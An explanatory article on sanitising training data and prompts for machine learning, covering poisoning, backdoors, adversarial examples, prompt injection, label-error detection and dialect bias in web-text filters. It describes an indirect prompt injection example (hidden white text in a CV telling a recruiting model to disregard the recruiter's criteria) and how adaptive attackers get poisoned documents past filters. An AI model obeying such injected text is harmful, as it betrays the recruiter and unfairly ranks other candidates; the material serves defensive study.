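# Input sanitisation for machine learning: what cleaning data and prompts removes, what it costs, and why it does not stop adaptive attackers

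## What does it mean to sanitise data for a machine learning system?

Input sanitisation is the practice of inspecting data, and changing or discarding some of it, before a machine learning system uses it. Such a system learns its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer, so it learns wrong behaviour from wrong examples. Even a system that learned from good examples can fail on a single odd input. Some bad data comes from honest mistakes, such as a photograph with the wrong label, and some comes from people who want the system to fail or to serve their purposes. "Sanitisation" can also mean removing personal details from records, but the aim there is to protect the people the data describe.

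### Where a sanitiser can sit

Suppose a firm builds a tool to help recruiters sift job applications. The tool runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

The model's developer starts by collecting an enormous amount of text, much of it from the open web. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a catalogue of attacks and defences from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, point out that usually no single body controls all the data behind a large model. A dataset may be just a list of labels and links to files on other people's servers. If a sanitiser checks those files only when someone compiles the list, it will miss anything a server's owner changes before the next download, so it has to check the downloaded files.

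The developer then trains the model on the collected text, a stage known as pre-training. A sanitiser can clean the text before this stage, but it has to be automatic because there is too much text for people to read. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) calls checking the documents one by one "virtually impossible".

The next stage is fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller set of examples chosen for the job, here perhaps a few thousand CVs with a recruiter's verdict on each. People can read that many CVs, but the firm has probably downloaded the pre-trained model from somebody else, and cleaning the CVs does not clean the data used for pre-training. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of attacks on training data, also describes firms that give their data to an outside company to do all the training. If that company is the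 attacker, a sanitiser on the firm's side will find nothing, and the firm can only test the finished model.

At the prediction stage, a recruiter uploads a CV to the running tool and the model assesses it. A sanitiser can clean the CV before it reaches the model. A sanitiser for training data can take days and compare millions of items with each other, but this one has only a single CV to work with and must finish while the recruiter waits.

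The firm may later turn the tool into an agent, a program that calls the model repeatedly, runs whatever software tool the model selects, and puts the result into the model's next prompt. The agent might open a candidate's website or search the recruiter's inbox. Each result is new outside text that a check on the recruiter's original request would not cover, so a sanitiser has to process every result before it enters the next prompt.

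### Four things a sanitiser can do

A sanitiser can **reject** an item, which means discarding all of it. A sanitiser that only keeps or discards whole items is a filter. Vassilev and colleagues describe an early method, by Nelson and colleagues, that tests each training example and excludes it if adding it makes the model less accurate.

To **repair** an item, the sanitiser keeps it and corrects the faulty part. For example, it keeps a photograph of a cat labelled "dog" in the training set and changes the label to "cat".

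The sanitiser **normalises** text by converting different ways of writing the same thing into one standard form. For example, it replaces a Cyrillic letter that looks exactly like a Latin "a" with the Latin "a", so that words that look the same to a reader are also the same to the model.

A sanitiser can rewrite an input, changing the wording in a way intended to keep the meaning. Paraphrasing a user's message before it reaches the model can break an attack that depends on an exact sequence of characters, but an attack that depends on the message's meaning may survive a good paraphrase.

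All four can damage good data. Filtering discards the rest of a document along with the bad part, a repair can replace a right label with a wrong one, and normalising can erase a distinction that matters, such as the one between Cyrillic and Latin letters in a Russian text. Vassilev and colleagues warn that paraphrasing may be expensive and make the model perform worse. How well a system does its legitimate task after sanitisation is called its utility.

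### Errors do not react to the filter, and attackers do

Two numbers describe how well a filter works. Its recall is the share of bad items it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of good items it flags.

Suppose a filter has a recall of 90% on photographs that tired annotators mislabel. Next year's annotators will make much the same mistakes, since they have no reason to make ones that are harder to find, so the filter should still catch about nine in ten. But an attacker who loses nine items out of ten can study the one that got through and send more like it. Recall on attacks therefore describes only the attacks in the test, and it can fall once attackers adapt.

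The attacks differ mainly in when they happen. In data poisoning, the attacker plants training examples before or during training to change what the trained model does. Sometimes the aim is to make the model worse at everything, which Cinà and colleagues call indiscriminate poisoning. They distinguish it from targeted poisoning, where the attacker wants the model to get a few particular inputs wrong. In one indiscriminate attack, summarised by Vassilev and colleagues, Nelson and colleagues built junk emails full of words from legitimate mail. A spam filter trained on them learned to treat those words as signs of spam and blocked more real messages.

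A backdoor is behaviour planted by poisoning that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In the first published example, from 2017, Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some of the training images and changed the labels on those images to a class of their choice. The trained classifier put any image with the patch into that class. Backdoors are hard to find because the model can behave normally on inputs without the trigger, so testing it on clean images may not reveal them.

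To create an adversarial example, an attacker slightly alters an input at prediction time, without changing the model, so that a properly trained model makes a wrong prediction. Real attackers often use cruder methods than the mathematical optimisation in textbook cases. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake websites that collect passwords). Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made mostly by cropping, masking or blurring images.

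In a prompt injection attack, the attacker places instructions in text that a language model reads as data, and the model follows them. For example, without logging in to a recruiter's tool, a job candidate could hide a line in a CV, in white letters on a white page, that tells the model to disregard the recruiter's criteria and recommend an interview. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the hostile text arrives in material that the system fetches or receives, not in what the user types.

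Any of these people may be an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence or can probe it, and who revises the attack to get past it. Adaptive attackers differ in how much they can learn about the system. Cinà and colleagues use "white-box" for an attacker with complete knowledge of it. They admit that this is not always realistic but consider it useful for working out the worst case. A "black-box" attacker might send in inputs and watch the outputs, or train a substitute model, attack that, and hope the attack also works on the real system. Many evaluations include no adaptive attacker and use a static benchmark, a fixed list of attacks written without regard to the defence under test. Vassilev and colleagues want researchers who propose a defence to try to break it themselves, because new defences often look very strong and then fail quickly against attacks their designers had not foreseen.

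### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Web programmers have dealt with hostile input for decades, and they have a fix that works for one important case, SQL injection. Many websites keep their records in a database and query it in SQL, a formal language for database queries. A careless program builds each query by inserting the visitor's input into a partly written SQL command. An attacker can then type a fragment of SQL where the program expects a name or a password, and the database runs the fragment as part of the command. For example, the fragment might add an always-true condition to the password check, which lets the attacker in without a password.

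One remedy is escaping, in which the program marks every quotation mark in the visitor's text so that the database treats it as an ordinary character and not as the end of the text. This can work because the grammar of SQL fixes exactly which characters end a piece of quoted text, but it is easy to get wrong. *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications* (Su and Wassermann, 2006) gives the example of an online shop whose page escapes the quotation marks in both of the fields it receives. One field holds a number, and SQL does not put numbers in quotes, so an attacker can add a condition there without typing a quotation mark. The page then lists every stored card number. Forbidding quotation marks altogether leaves the same gap and also rejects legitimate names such as O'Brian.

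Su and Wassermann used the grammar more directly. Any valid SQL query has a parse tree, a diagram that shows how its parts fit together. Legitimate input fills one slot in the tree, as a single name or number. They defined an attack as input that extends beyond its slot and changes the structure of the query around it. Their tool, SQLCheck, puts markers around the user's input and blocks the finished query if the marked text does not fit a permitted slot. In tests on real web applications, using lists of real attacks and legitimate inputs, it blocked every attack and allowed every legitimate input, taking about 3 milliseconds per query.

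Parameterised queries remove even the need to check input for attacks. The developer writes the complete SQL command first, with blanks in it, and passes the visitor's text to the database separately as a value for a blank. If somebody types an attack into the name field, the database searches for a customer with that name. The *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a web security nonprofit, recommends this method and labels the escaping of all user input "strongly discouraged".

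Vassilev and colleagues compare prompt injection to SQL injection because an LLM receives data and instructions through one channel, which they call a similar flaw. On 8 December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the government body that advises on computer security, published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C argues that the comparison is dangerous. He accepts that the two look alike at first, but argues that the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over to prompt injection. A database engine handles commands and values differently, so engineers can enforce a boundary between them. An LLM only predicts the next token from a run of tokens, and the recruiter's instructions and the candidate's CV are both part of that run.

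SQLCheck would not work on a CV because it would need a grammar that identifies which sentences are commands to the model. English has no such grammar, since whether a sentence works as an instruction depends on what the model does with it. An honest CV may end with a request to contact a former manager, which has the form of an instruction, while a hostile one may contain only statements, such as a claim that the firm has already approved the candidate.

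Developers can put labels around the CV to mark it as data, or train the model to prioritise the recruiter's instructions, and David C agrees that such measures make attacks harder. He is much more wary of blocking known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully fixed, and he would rather limit what a system can do after a successful attack, for instance by not giving powerful tools to a model that reads strangers' emails.

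He argues persuasively that no sanitiser can guarantee protection, because nothing in the way an LLM processes text enforces a boundary between data and instructions. Only tests can show how often a well-trained model behind a good filter will follow instructions in a hostile CV, and the results will depend on how hard the attackers in those tests try.

### What 99% recall means when attacks are rare

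Suppose a developer has collected 100 million documents for pre-training, and 250 of them are hostile. That number of hostile documents is realistic, since *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that as few as 250 poisoned examples could plant a backdoor at every model size in the study. Suppose also that the developer's filter has a recall of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%, and that these optimistic figures hold up.

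Of the 250 hostile documents it catches 0.99 × 250, or about 247, and leaves two or three. Of the 99,999,750 good documents it discards 1%, which is almost exactly a million. The chance that a discarded document really was hostile is

hostile documents caught ÷ all documents discarded = 247.5 ÷ (247.5 + 999,997.5) ≈ 0.00025

or about one in 4,000. This looks absurdly low for a filter that is "99% accurate", but the arithmetic is right. Good documents outnumber hostile ones by 400,000 to one, so a small error rate on the good ones swamps everything else.

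Losing a million documents out of 100 million may not matter much if the losses are random, but they may not be. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* warns that rule-based filtering at this scale misses many bad items and can erase the experiences of marginalised groups. People could review the discarded documents and restore the good ones, but at a minute each, a million documents would take nearly 17,000 hours, or about eight years of one person's full-time work. A large company could pay for that, but its reviewers would have to spot one hostile document among about every 4,000 harmless ones.

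Two or three remaining documents are far fewer than the 250 the attacker needs, so the filter stops the attack. But if the attacker submits a hundred times as many hostile documents, 25,000, the filter still catches 99% of them and 250 get through. In general, an attacker who needs 250 documents to survive has to submit 250 ÷ (1 − recall). Increasing recall to 99.9% raises this to 250,000, which is a real obstacle if placing each document takes money or effort, but a minor one if a script can publish web pages for almost nothing. A flood of similar pages is also easier to notice than 250 scattered ones.

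The formula treats each hostile document as having an independent 1% chance of getting past the filter. But an adaptive attacker who has a copy of the filter, or can see what it lets through, can revise one document until it passes and then submit 250 close variants. The filter's recall on those documents could be close to zero, while its recall on last year's attacks is still 99%.

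## How are honest errors found, and does removing them help the model?

Honest errors are easier to clean up than attacks, because nobody revises them to get past the filter. Researchers have mostly studied them in tables of records, where each row describes a person or thing and one column, the label, holds the answer that a model should learn to predict. Tae, Roh and colleagues (2019), in *Data Cleaning for Accurate, Fair, and Robust Models*, use a toy table of six people:

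| Name | Gender | Age | High income (label) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| John | M | 20 | yes |
| Joe | M | 20 | no |
| Joseph | M | 20 | no |
| Sally | F | 30 | yes |
| Sally | F | 40 | no |
| Sally | F | 300 | yes |

Joe and Joseph look like one person entered twice. A program can find such duplicates by comparing a field that should be unique, such as an email address, or by scoring how similar two whole rows are. Scoring similarity catches more duplicates but also merges different people. Joe and Joseph could be two men aged 20, and the Sallys aged 30 and 40 could be one woman recorded ten years apart.

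The age of 300 is an outlier, a value far from the rest. One common rule flags any value more than three standard deviations from the mean of its column. It misses the 300 because that value itself raises the mean to 72 and the standard deviation to over 100, which puts it only about two standard deviations above the mean. A rule based on the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the values, catches the 300. The middle half of these ages runs from 20 to 37.5, and the rule flags any value more than one and a half times that width outside it, which here means any age above about 64.

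Missing values are easy to find because the cell is empty, but deciding how to handle them is harder. The usual choices are to delete the row or to impute the value, which means filling the gap with a guess such as the column's average.

Wrong labels are the hardest errors to find. If John's label should have been "no", nothing in the table shows the mistake, so the usual approach is to train a model and look for labels that disagree with its predictions.

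### Why cleaning can help without adding information

Suppose x is a record, y is the right answer for it, and z is a cleaned version of x that a program computes from x alone. A theorem called the data processing inequality then holds:

I(x, y) ≥ I(z, y)

Here I is the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The cleaned record z reveals at most as much about the right answer as the original record x. Anyone who has x could run the program and get z, so z cannot contain information about the answer that x lacked. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, also prove that with two classes, the best possible classifier working from z makes at least as many errors as the best possible classifier working from x.

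The theorem does not cover a clerk who phones Sally and asks how old she is, because the clerk's correction depends on information outside the record.

It also compares only ideal classifiers, which know the exact probability of each class for every record. A real model has to estimate those probabilities from a limited number of examples, and it can mistake chance patterns in irrelevant data for real ones. Turgeman and Tirer worked this out for a simple case in which each class is a round cloud of points in d dimensions. Their classifier averages N training examples from each class and assigns a new point to the class with the nearer average. Its chance of error is roughly

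Q( √S ÷ √(1 + (d/2S + 1)/N + d/(4SN²)) )

where Q(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds t, and √S is the distance from the centre of each cloud to the midpoint between them, in standard deviations of the noise.

With S = 4, ten examples per class and 1,000 dimensions, the formula gives an error of about 30%. If preprocessing discards 900 dimensions that contain only noise, the error falls to about 10%. With unlimited training examples, the terms divided by N vanish, and the error is 2.3% with or without the preprocessing.

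Turgeman and Tirer prove that this approximate error falls for any finite number of examples if the training set is balanced between the classes and the preprocessing keeps the full distance between the two centres. Choosing which dimensions to keep also requires information, which in their construction comes from many unlabelled examples. A cleaning program that removes the wrong dimensions loses part of the signal, and training on the cleaned data cannot recover it.

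### Confident learning, step by step

Confident learning, which Northcutt and colleagues published in 2021, is a popular way to find wrong labels. The free software package cleanlab implements it.

The method starts by getting a prediction for each photograph from a model that did not train on it, because a model that did may have memorised its label. The user splits the photographs into, say, five groups, trains a model on four of them, predicts the labels of the fifth, and repeats until every photograph has a prediction. In Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, image networks trained for so long that they reproduced 99–100% of the wrong labels in their training data. Comparing their predictions with the labels then exposed at most 1% of the wrong labels on two sets of images labelled by people.

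Here are some invented out-of-sample probabilities:

| Photo | Given label | P(cat) | P(dog) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | cat | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| B | cat | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| C | cat | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| D | cat | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| E | cat | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| F | dog | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| G | dog | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| H | dog | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| I | dog | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| J | dog | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Next, each class gets its own threshold, which is the average probability the model assigns to that class across the photographs labelled with it. For "cat" this is (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.85 + 0.60 + 0.10) ÷ 5 = 0.68, and for "dog" it is (0.90 + 0.80 + 0.75 + 0.35 + 0.20) ÷ 5 = 0.60. Separate thresholds allow for a model that generally assigns lower probabilities to one class than to the other.

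A photograph then counts as a likely cat if its P(cat) is at least 0.68, and as a likely dog if its P(dog) is at least 0.60. (If a photograph reached both thresholds, the larger probability would decide.) D and I reach neither, so they stay out of the count. A cruder rule that flagged every disagreement between model and label would have flagged I, where the model leans only mildly towards "cat". The other eight photographs give this table:

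| | Likely cat | Likely dog |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Given label "cat" | 3 | 1 |
| Given label "dog" | 1 | 3 |

The suspected errors are the two photographs off the diagonal, E and J. To estimate the error rate of the whole set, the method scales each row to sum to five, the number of photographs with that label. Each 1 becomes 1.25, so the estimate is 2.5 wrong labels out of ten, or 25%. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth, 2025) describes two rules for choosing which examples to remove. One selects the examples whose given label has the lowest probability, and the other selects those where another class's probability exceeds the given label's by the most. Both rules select E and J here.

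Confident learning is one of many methods for detecting wrong labels. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, October 2025) compared a range of these methods on images and tables, with both artificial and real label errors. If 8% of the training labels were wrong, each method flagged the 8% of examples it scored as most suspicious, and its result was the share of wrong labels it missed. Each wrong label missed therefore meant one correct label flagged, so this share reflects both kinds of mistake.

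No method was best in every case. The most dependable one averages the model's probabilities for each example over the whole of training, then flags the examples where another class most outscores the given label. It needs only one training run and uses predictions on the training examples themselves. Early predictions can still disagree with wrong labels because networks tend to learn common patterns before they memorise individual errors. Pickler and colleagues found that out-of-sample predictions gave no consistent advantage, and that most methods other than confident learning did better without them. A real user would also have to guess the budget, since the share of wrong labels isn't known in advance.

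### When cleaning raised accuracy

The broadest early test of whether any of this helps is Li, Rao and colleagues (2019), *CleanML*. They took 14 real datasets and seven standard classifiers, such as logistic regression and random forests, and applied the common cleaning methods for each kind of error. For each combination they split the data into training and test sets at random 20 times and used a statistical test to decide whether cleaning had raised accuracy, lowered it or made no clear difference. (On lopsided datasets they used the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flagged items that are truly positive.)

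| Kind of error | Raised | No clear change | Lowered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missing values | 49% | 27% | 24% |
| Wrong labels | 47% | 38% | 15% |
| Outliers | 31% | 61% | 8% |
| Inconsistent spellings | 12% | 88% | 0% |
| Duplicates | 11% | 67% | 22% |

The row for missing values compares imputing them with deleting the incomplete records. Merging duplicates hurt twice as often as it helped, because the detectors merged many records that were not duplicates. HoloClean, a complex statistical repair program, was no better than filling in missing values with averages.

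The figure for wrong labels overstates the benefit of cleaning. Half of those experiments cleaned the training labels and retrained the model. Accuracy rose in 17 of these, fell in 20 and showed no clear change in 54. The other half kept the same model and cleaned only the test labels, and accuracy rose in 68 of 91. But cleanlab uses a model's predictions to correct labels, so a model's score should rise when cleanlab corrects the test labels. Most of the label errors were also artificial. In the one dataset with real label errors, a collection of clothing records, automatic cleaning lowered accuracy in 9 of 14 experiments, while labels corrected by hand gave better results than the best automatic method. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, because the people correcting the labels had knowledge that was not in the dataset.

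Choosing the cleaning method by its results on held-out data reduced the harm. Outlier cleaning then never lowered accuracy, but merging duplicates still did in three of eight cases.

Later work on neural networks reports much larger gains. In a preliminary paper, Li, Fan and colleagues removed the examples their detector flagged and retrained. Test accuracy rose in all 22 settings with wrong labels, by 11.6 points on average and by up to 47. Removing the same number of random examples changed it by less than two points. Confident learning did about as well as their detector.

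One detector uses the gradient, which describes how training on an example would change the network's weights. Once the network has memorised a wrong label, that change becomes very small, but its pattern across the weights still looks more like that of another class than that of the labelled class.

These results probably differ from CleanML's in large part because the data were worse. CleanML flipped 5% of the labels, sometimes in only one class, whereas 5% to 60% were wrong in the 2026 experiments. Those networks had also trained well past their best point, until they had memorised nearly all the errors, which left more damage to undo.

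### Errors that the whole dataset shares

Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, checked confident learning against people's judgement of real errors. RVL-CDIP is the standard benchmark for programs that sort scanned pages into types such as letter, memo and invoice. Its 400,000 pages come from lawsuits against American tobacco companies. Seven student volunteers spent about two years checking every label, and the project lead reviewed each case they marked as wrong or doubtful. They found that 11.8% of the labels in the 40,000-page test set were wrong or doubtful.

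Confident learning, run with eleven different models, estimated the figure at 2.0% to 6.0%. With its default settings it found only 10.5% to 22.8% of the wrong labels, and about half of the pages it flagged had no errors. The most accurate of the eleven models found the fewest errors. The cruder rule of flagging every disagreement found more of the wrong labels, between 23.5% and 38.4%.

The errors go undetected because they follow a pattern. Nobody had published definitions of the 16 categories, and nearly a third of the pages labelled "letter" were mislabelled. Of those that the reviewers could relabel, 84% were memos. A model that trains on thousands of memos labelled "letter" learns to classify such memos as letters, so its predictions match the wrong labels in the test set. Out-of-sample predictions do not reveal the errors either, because the held-out pages contain the same mistake.

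The 11.8% figure is open to dispute because the reviewers wrote the category definitions themselves, and their agreement on a sample of 1,500 pages scored 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Across the full dataset, about half of the errors were pages that fit none of the 16 categories, and a detector choosing among those categories might be expected to miss them. But confident learning did little better on pages with a clear correct label, where it found 11% to 26% of the errors.

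Every model that Larson and Leach retrained on hand-corrected labels improved on about 1,000 pages from other sources, by 1.6 to 9.6 points when each category counts equally.

The duplicates in RVL-CDIP distort the test more than the training. About 35% of the test pages have a near-copy among the training pages, often the same form filled in with different details. Larson and Leach found them by shortlisting the ten most similar training pages for each test page, then comparing details of the images and the text. On pairs they had judged by hand, this method found 83% of the true matches and produced no false ones.

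A simple text classifier scored 88.9% on the full test set and 84.7% after the pages with near-copies were removed. The lower score partly reflects a different mix of pages, since forms and invoices have far more near-copies than handwritten notes, but it is a better guide to how the classifier would do on pages unlike those it trained on. Removing duplicates can therefore be worthwhile even when it lowers measured accuracy.

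### Rare examples look like errors

In the worked example, suppose E is a dog that an annotator mislabelled, while J is a correctly labelled hairless dog from a breed the model has hardly seen. We can't distinguish the two cases using the table of probabilities. A detector of this kind measures how far a label departs from the usual pattern in the data, so it tends to miss mistakes that are common and to flag correct labels on unusual examples.

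Pellegrino and colleagues build training methods on the assumption that examples that are difficult for a model are likely to be mislabelled. After a first pass that uses all the data, one method ignores any example whose given label gets a probability below some cutoff. They report that this makes wrong labels easier to find in standard image sets with corrupted labels. Focal loss, an older technique, instead gives difficult examples extra weight. Which approach is right depends on why the examples are difficult, and a low probability alone does not show that. With a cutoff of 0.3, the method would ignore photograph J for the rest of training, and the model would lose one of its few examples of a hairless dog. Pellegrino and colleagues mainly score their methods on how well they detect errors, which would not show the harm from losing such examples.

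An average error rate can also hide the loss of rare examples. Suppose a set of 1,000 correctly labelled photographs has 950 of common breeds and 50 of rare ones, and a filter wrongly flags 1% of the common and 20% of the rare. Its overall false positive rate is only about 2%, but it removes a fifth of the rare-breed photographs. A model trained on what is left will probably be even less confident about the remaining ones, so a second round of filtering could remove more. Filters for web text have the same problem with minority dialects.

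When the records describe people, cleaning can harm some groups more than others. *Fairness and Missing Values* (2019) warns that discarding or altering rows with missing values can have an important effect on fairness. If women leave a salary question blank twice as often as men, for instance, deleting incomplete rows removes women at twice the rate of men. In *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making*, Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues examined which rows common error detectors flag in five research datasets, and whether automated cleaning changes how fairly a model treats people of different sex, race and age. They conclude in their title that cleaning can hurt fairness, which doesn't mean that it usually does.

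### Why the order of cleaning matters

In Tae and colleagues' example of six people, one repair can undo another. In the original table, one of the three men has a high income, compared with two of the three women. Suppose the developer wants these shares to be equal, so that a model does not learn to favour one group. Giving John, the high-earning man, a weight of 4 would raise the men's share to 4 ÷ (4 + 1 + 1), or two thirds, which matches the women's. But if a program then merges Joe and Joseph into one row of weight 1, the men's share rises to 4 ÷ 5, and if it also deletes the 300-year-old Sally as an outlier, the women's share falls to a half, leaving a gap in the men's favour.

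Tae and colleagues therefore designed MLClean, a system that removes outliers and merges duplicates before it adjusts the weights. On the toy table, both shares end up at one half. MLClean cannot distinguish a typing error from a value planted by an attacker, so the age of 300 could be either. Deleting the row removes the bad value in both cases, but if it was a typing error, correcting the age would have kept a high-earning woman in the data.

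They added duplicates and poisoned examples to two standard datasets, one of census records and one of German credit applicants, and then tried the same steps on them. Their fairness score divides one group's rate of favourable predictions by the other's, so a score of 1 means equal rates. The groups are men and women in the census data, and old and young people in the credit data.

| Steps, in order | Accuracy (census / credit) | Fairness (census / credit) |
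| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.719 / 0.628 | 0.048 / 0.650 |
| Remove poison only | 0.791 / 0.667 | 0.095 / 0.764 |
| Merge duplicates only | 0.719 / 0.585 | 0.048 / 0.718 |
| Reweight only | 0.731 / 0.614 | 0.400 / 1.005 |
| Reweight, remove poison, merge | 0.786 / 0.662 | 0.375 / 0.831 |
| Remove poison, merge, reweight | 0.780 / 0.657 | 0.684 / 0.874 |

On the census data, moving the reweighting from first to last raised the fairness score from 0.375 to 0.684 and lowered accuracy by less than one point. MLClean matched the results in the last row in less than half the time, because it looks for duplicates only within the groups of similar records it has already formed to find outliers. Merging duplicates on its own did not improve accuracy on the census data and lowered it by four points on the credit data, although Tae and colleagues write that it improved accuracy.

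Removing the poison improved accuracy the most and also made the predictions somewhat fairer. But these results are preliminary, from a four-page workshop paper, and Tae and colleagues used an existing attack without adapting it to their outlier filter.

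## What useful text do web-scale filters throw away?

Developers can correct a mislabelled example by replacing its label, but pre-training web text has no labels. They must decide what counts as rubbish, then find rules that take little enough compute to run on billions of pages.

### How a web page becomes training text

A forum thread in which people with breast cancer compare treatments would be useful text for a model that will answer health questions, but several common filters could remove it.

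A pipeline often starts with a list of blocked web addresses, which covers sites known for pornography or spam. This filter ignores the text of the page, so blocking a whole forum because of posts in one section also discards useful threads in the others.

Rules about length and repetition can also remove useful text. In 2020 Raffel and colleagues described C4, a collection of English text that they made from one month of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They dropped every line that had fewer than three words or did not end in a punctuation mark such as a full stop, and discarded pages with fewer than five sentences. These rules remove menus and buttons, but also replies such as "Same here", lists of drugs and most of the lines in many poems. Repetition rules, which discard pages that repeat the same phrases, catch spam but can also catch threads in which every reply quotes the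 one before.

A language identifier then estimates the probability that a page is in English, and C4 kept only pages that scored at least 0.99. The estimate depends on the kind of English in the identifier's training data, so a thread that switches between English and Spanish may score too low to be kept.

A blocklist removes any page that contains a listed word. The C4 blocklist includes "sex", so it would remove an entire forum thread if a single post discussed how chemotherapy affects a couple's sex life.

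A quality filter is usually a small model trained to distinguish reference text, often Wikipedia, from ordinary web pages. Some developers instead use perplexity, which measures how badly a simple language model trained on the reference text predicts the page. Both methods measure resemblance to the reference text, so an accurate but chatty thread can score poorly. A toxicity classifier, which estimates whether text is rude or abusive, might then flag posts in which patients swear about their tumours.

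*Data Management For Training Large Language Models*, a 2023 survey by Wang, Zhong and colleagues, gives the usual order of steps as quality filtering, deduplication and then toxicity filtering. It reports that quality filtering usually improves models even though it leaves less text to train on. But it also cites a 2021 experiment by Gao in which aggressive filtering made models worse at a wide range of tasks, because the filter's measure of quality was a poor proxy for what the models needed.

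### What the C4 blocklist removed

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) published versions of C4 with and without the blocklist so that other researchers could see what this one rule had removed. The list was originally meant to keep rude words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions.

| Version | Documents | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English pages before cleaning | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
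| Cleaned without the blocklist | 395 million | 198 billion |
| Cleaned with the blocklist | 365 million | 156 billion |

The blocklist removed about 8% of the documents that had passed the other rules, but 21% of their tokens. The removed documents averaged 1,400 tokens, while those it kept averaged about 430. A rule that a single word can trigger is more likely to remove long documents. If one word in 10,000 is on the list, and the listed words are scattered at random, a 400-word page has a 4% chance of containing one and a 4,000-word article has a 33% chance.

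Dodge and colleagues sorted a random sample of 100,000 removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine and health, or about law and politics. Some of the other 69% may have been removed correctly, since the list also targets hateful language, which can appear in a document on any subject.

They also found that mentions of a sexual orientation, such as "gay" or "bisexual", were more likely to be in removed documents than mentions of a race or ethnicity. In a random sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", they judged 22% of the "lesbian" documents and 36% of the "gay" ones to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. Most of this small sample was therefore text the list was meant to remove, but the false positive rate can still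 be high for a group whose ordinary vocabulary overlaps with the list.

The best-known result is that the blocklist removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Dodge and colleagues assigned each document to the variety of English it most resembled, using a classifier trained on tweets and US census data.

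Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, used the same classifier on the same two versions of C4. It labelled 447,032 documents as African American Language, their term for the dialect, in the version without the blocklist and 280,604 in the version with it, a loss of 37%. But three native speakers who read some of these documents found features of the dialect in fewer than half. The classifier was least accurate at its highest probabilities. The readers found such features in 45% of the documents it scored between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those it scored above 0.9. Many of the documents without these features were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The 42% figure therefore describes text that a classifier labelled as African American English, and perhaps most of that text was something else.

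The list also misses a lot of offensive text. Dodge and colleagues point out that people can write hateful things without using a listed word, and Deas and colleagues found listed words in C4 that writers had disguised with asterisks or odd spellings. Dodge and colleagues also note that some listed slurs are much less offensive when members of the targeted group use them about themselves, and they recommend against using blocklists to build datasets from the web.

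### Do trained filters treat dialect better?

Newer filters use trained models to score whole passages, so in principle they can take context into account. Deas and colleagues tested 16 of them, including language, toxicity and quality filters, on documents from RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered collection of web text. They compared each filter's average scores for African American Language and White Mainstream English, the variety common on Wikipedia. Thirteen of the 16 scored White Mainstream English more favourably. Surprisingly, two of the other three had been trained using Wikipedia as an example of good text.

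The test compared average scores without applying a cutoff, so it does not show how many documents each filter would discard. It also used documents that the dialect classifier had given a probability of at least 0.8, but in C4 the native speakers found features of the dialect in less than a third of such documents. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, some filters may have correctly scored the sample low because it was full of search terms.

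Deas and colleagues also tested the filters on transcripts of conversations between speakers of African American Language, along with tweets and hip hop lyrics. Eleven of the 16 filters were more likely to keep the conversations than the tweets or lyrics. The test did not include White Mainstream English, so it provides little evidence about bias between the two varieties. The web contains few transcripts of such conversations, and Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may have more effect than the filters on how much of the dialect reaches a model. The share of documents that their classifier identified as African American Language ranged from 0.18% in RedPajama-v2 to 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, a collection restricted to educational pages.

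### Models that have seen less abuse recognise it less well

According to Wang and colleagues' summary, Longpre and colleagues found in 2023 that filtering toxic text out of training data reduced models' toxic output, but also made them worse at identifying toxic text and at generalising to other tasks. Identifying toxic text matters because an assistant that cannot recognise an abusive request will struggle to refuse it.

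In 2025, Maini and colleagues and a separate team led by Li each trained fairly small models, with under 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), on text with toxic or otherwise harmful content filtered out, then fine-tuned them for safety. In both studies, some hostile prompts worked better on the filtered models than on models trained on unfiltered text.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran more attacks on the models from Maini's team. The filtered models were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning, and prompts containing several worked examples could get harmful answers from them. These findings don't overturn the 2023 result, but they suggest that filtering can weaken a model's ability to refuse harmful requests as well as its ability to recognise harmful text, although only for some attacks.

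O'Brien and colleagues offer an explanation they call speculation. A model needs no rare knowledge to write an insult, because it can put one together from words it has seen in harmless text. A filter therefore removes examples that would help the model recognise abuse but leaves it able to produce abuse. A precise scientific fact, however, may appear in only a few documents, and a model that has never read them may be unable to work it out.

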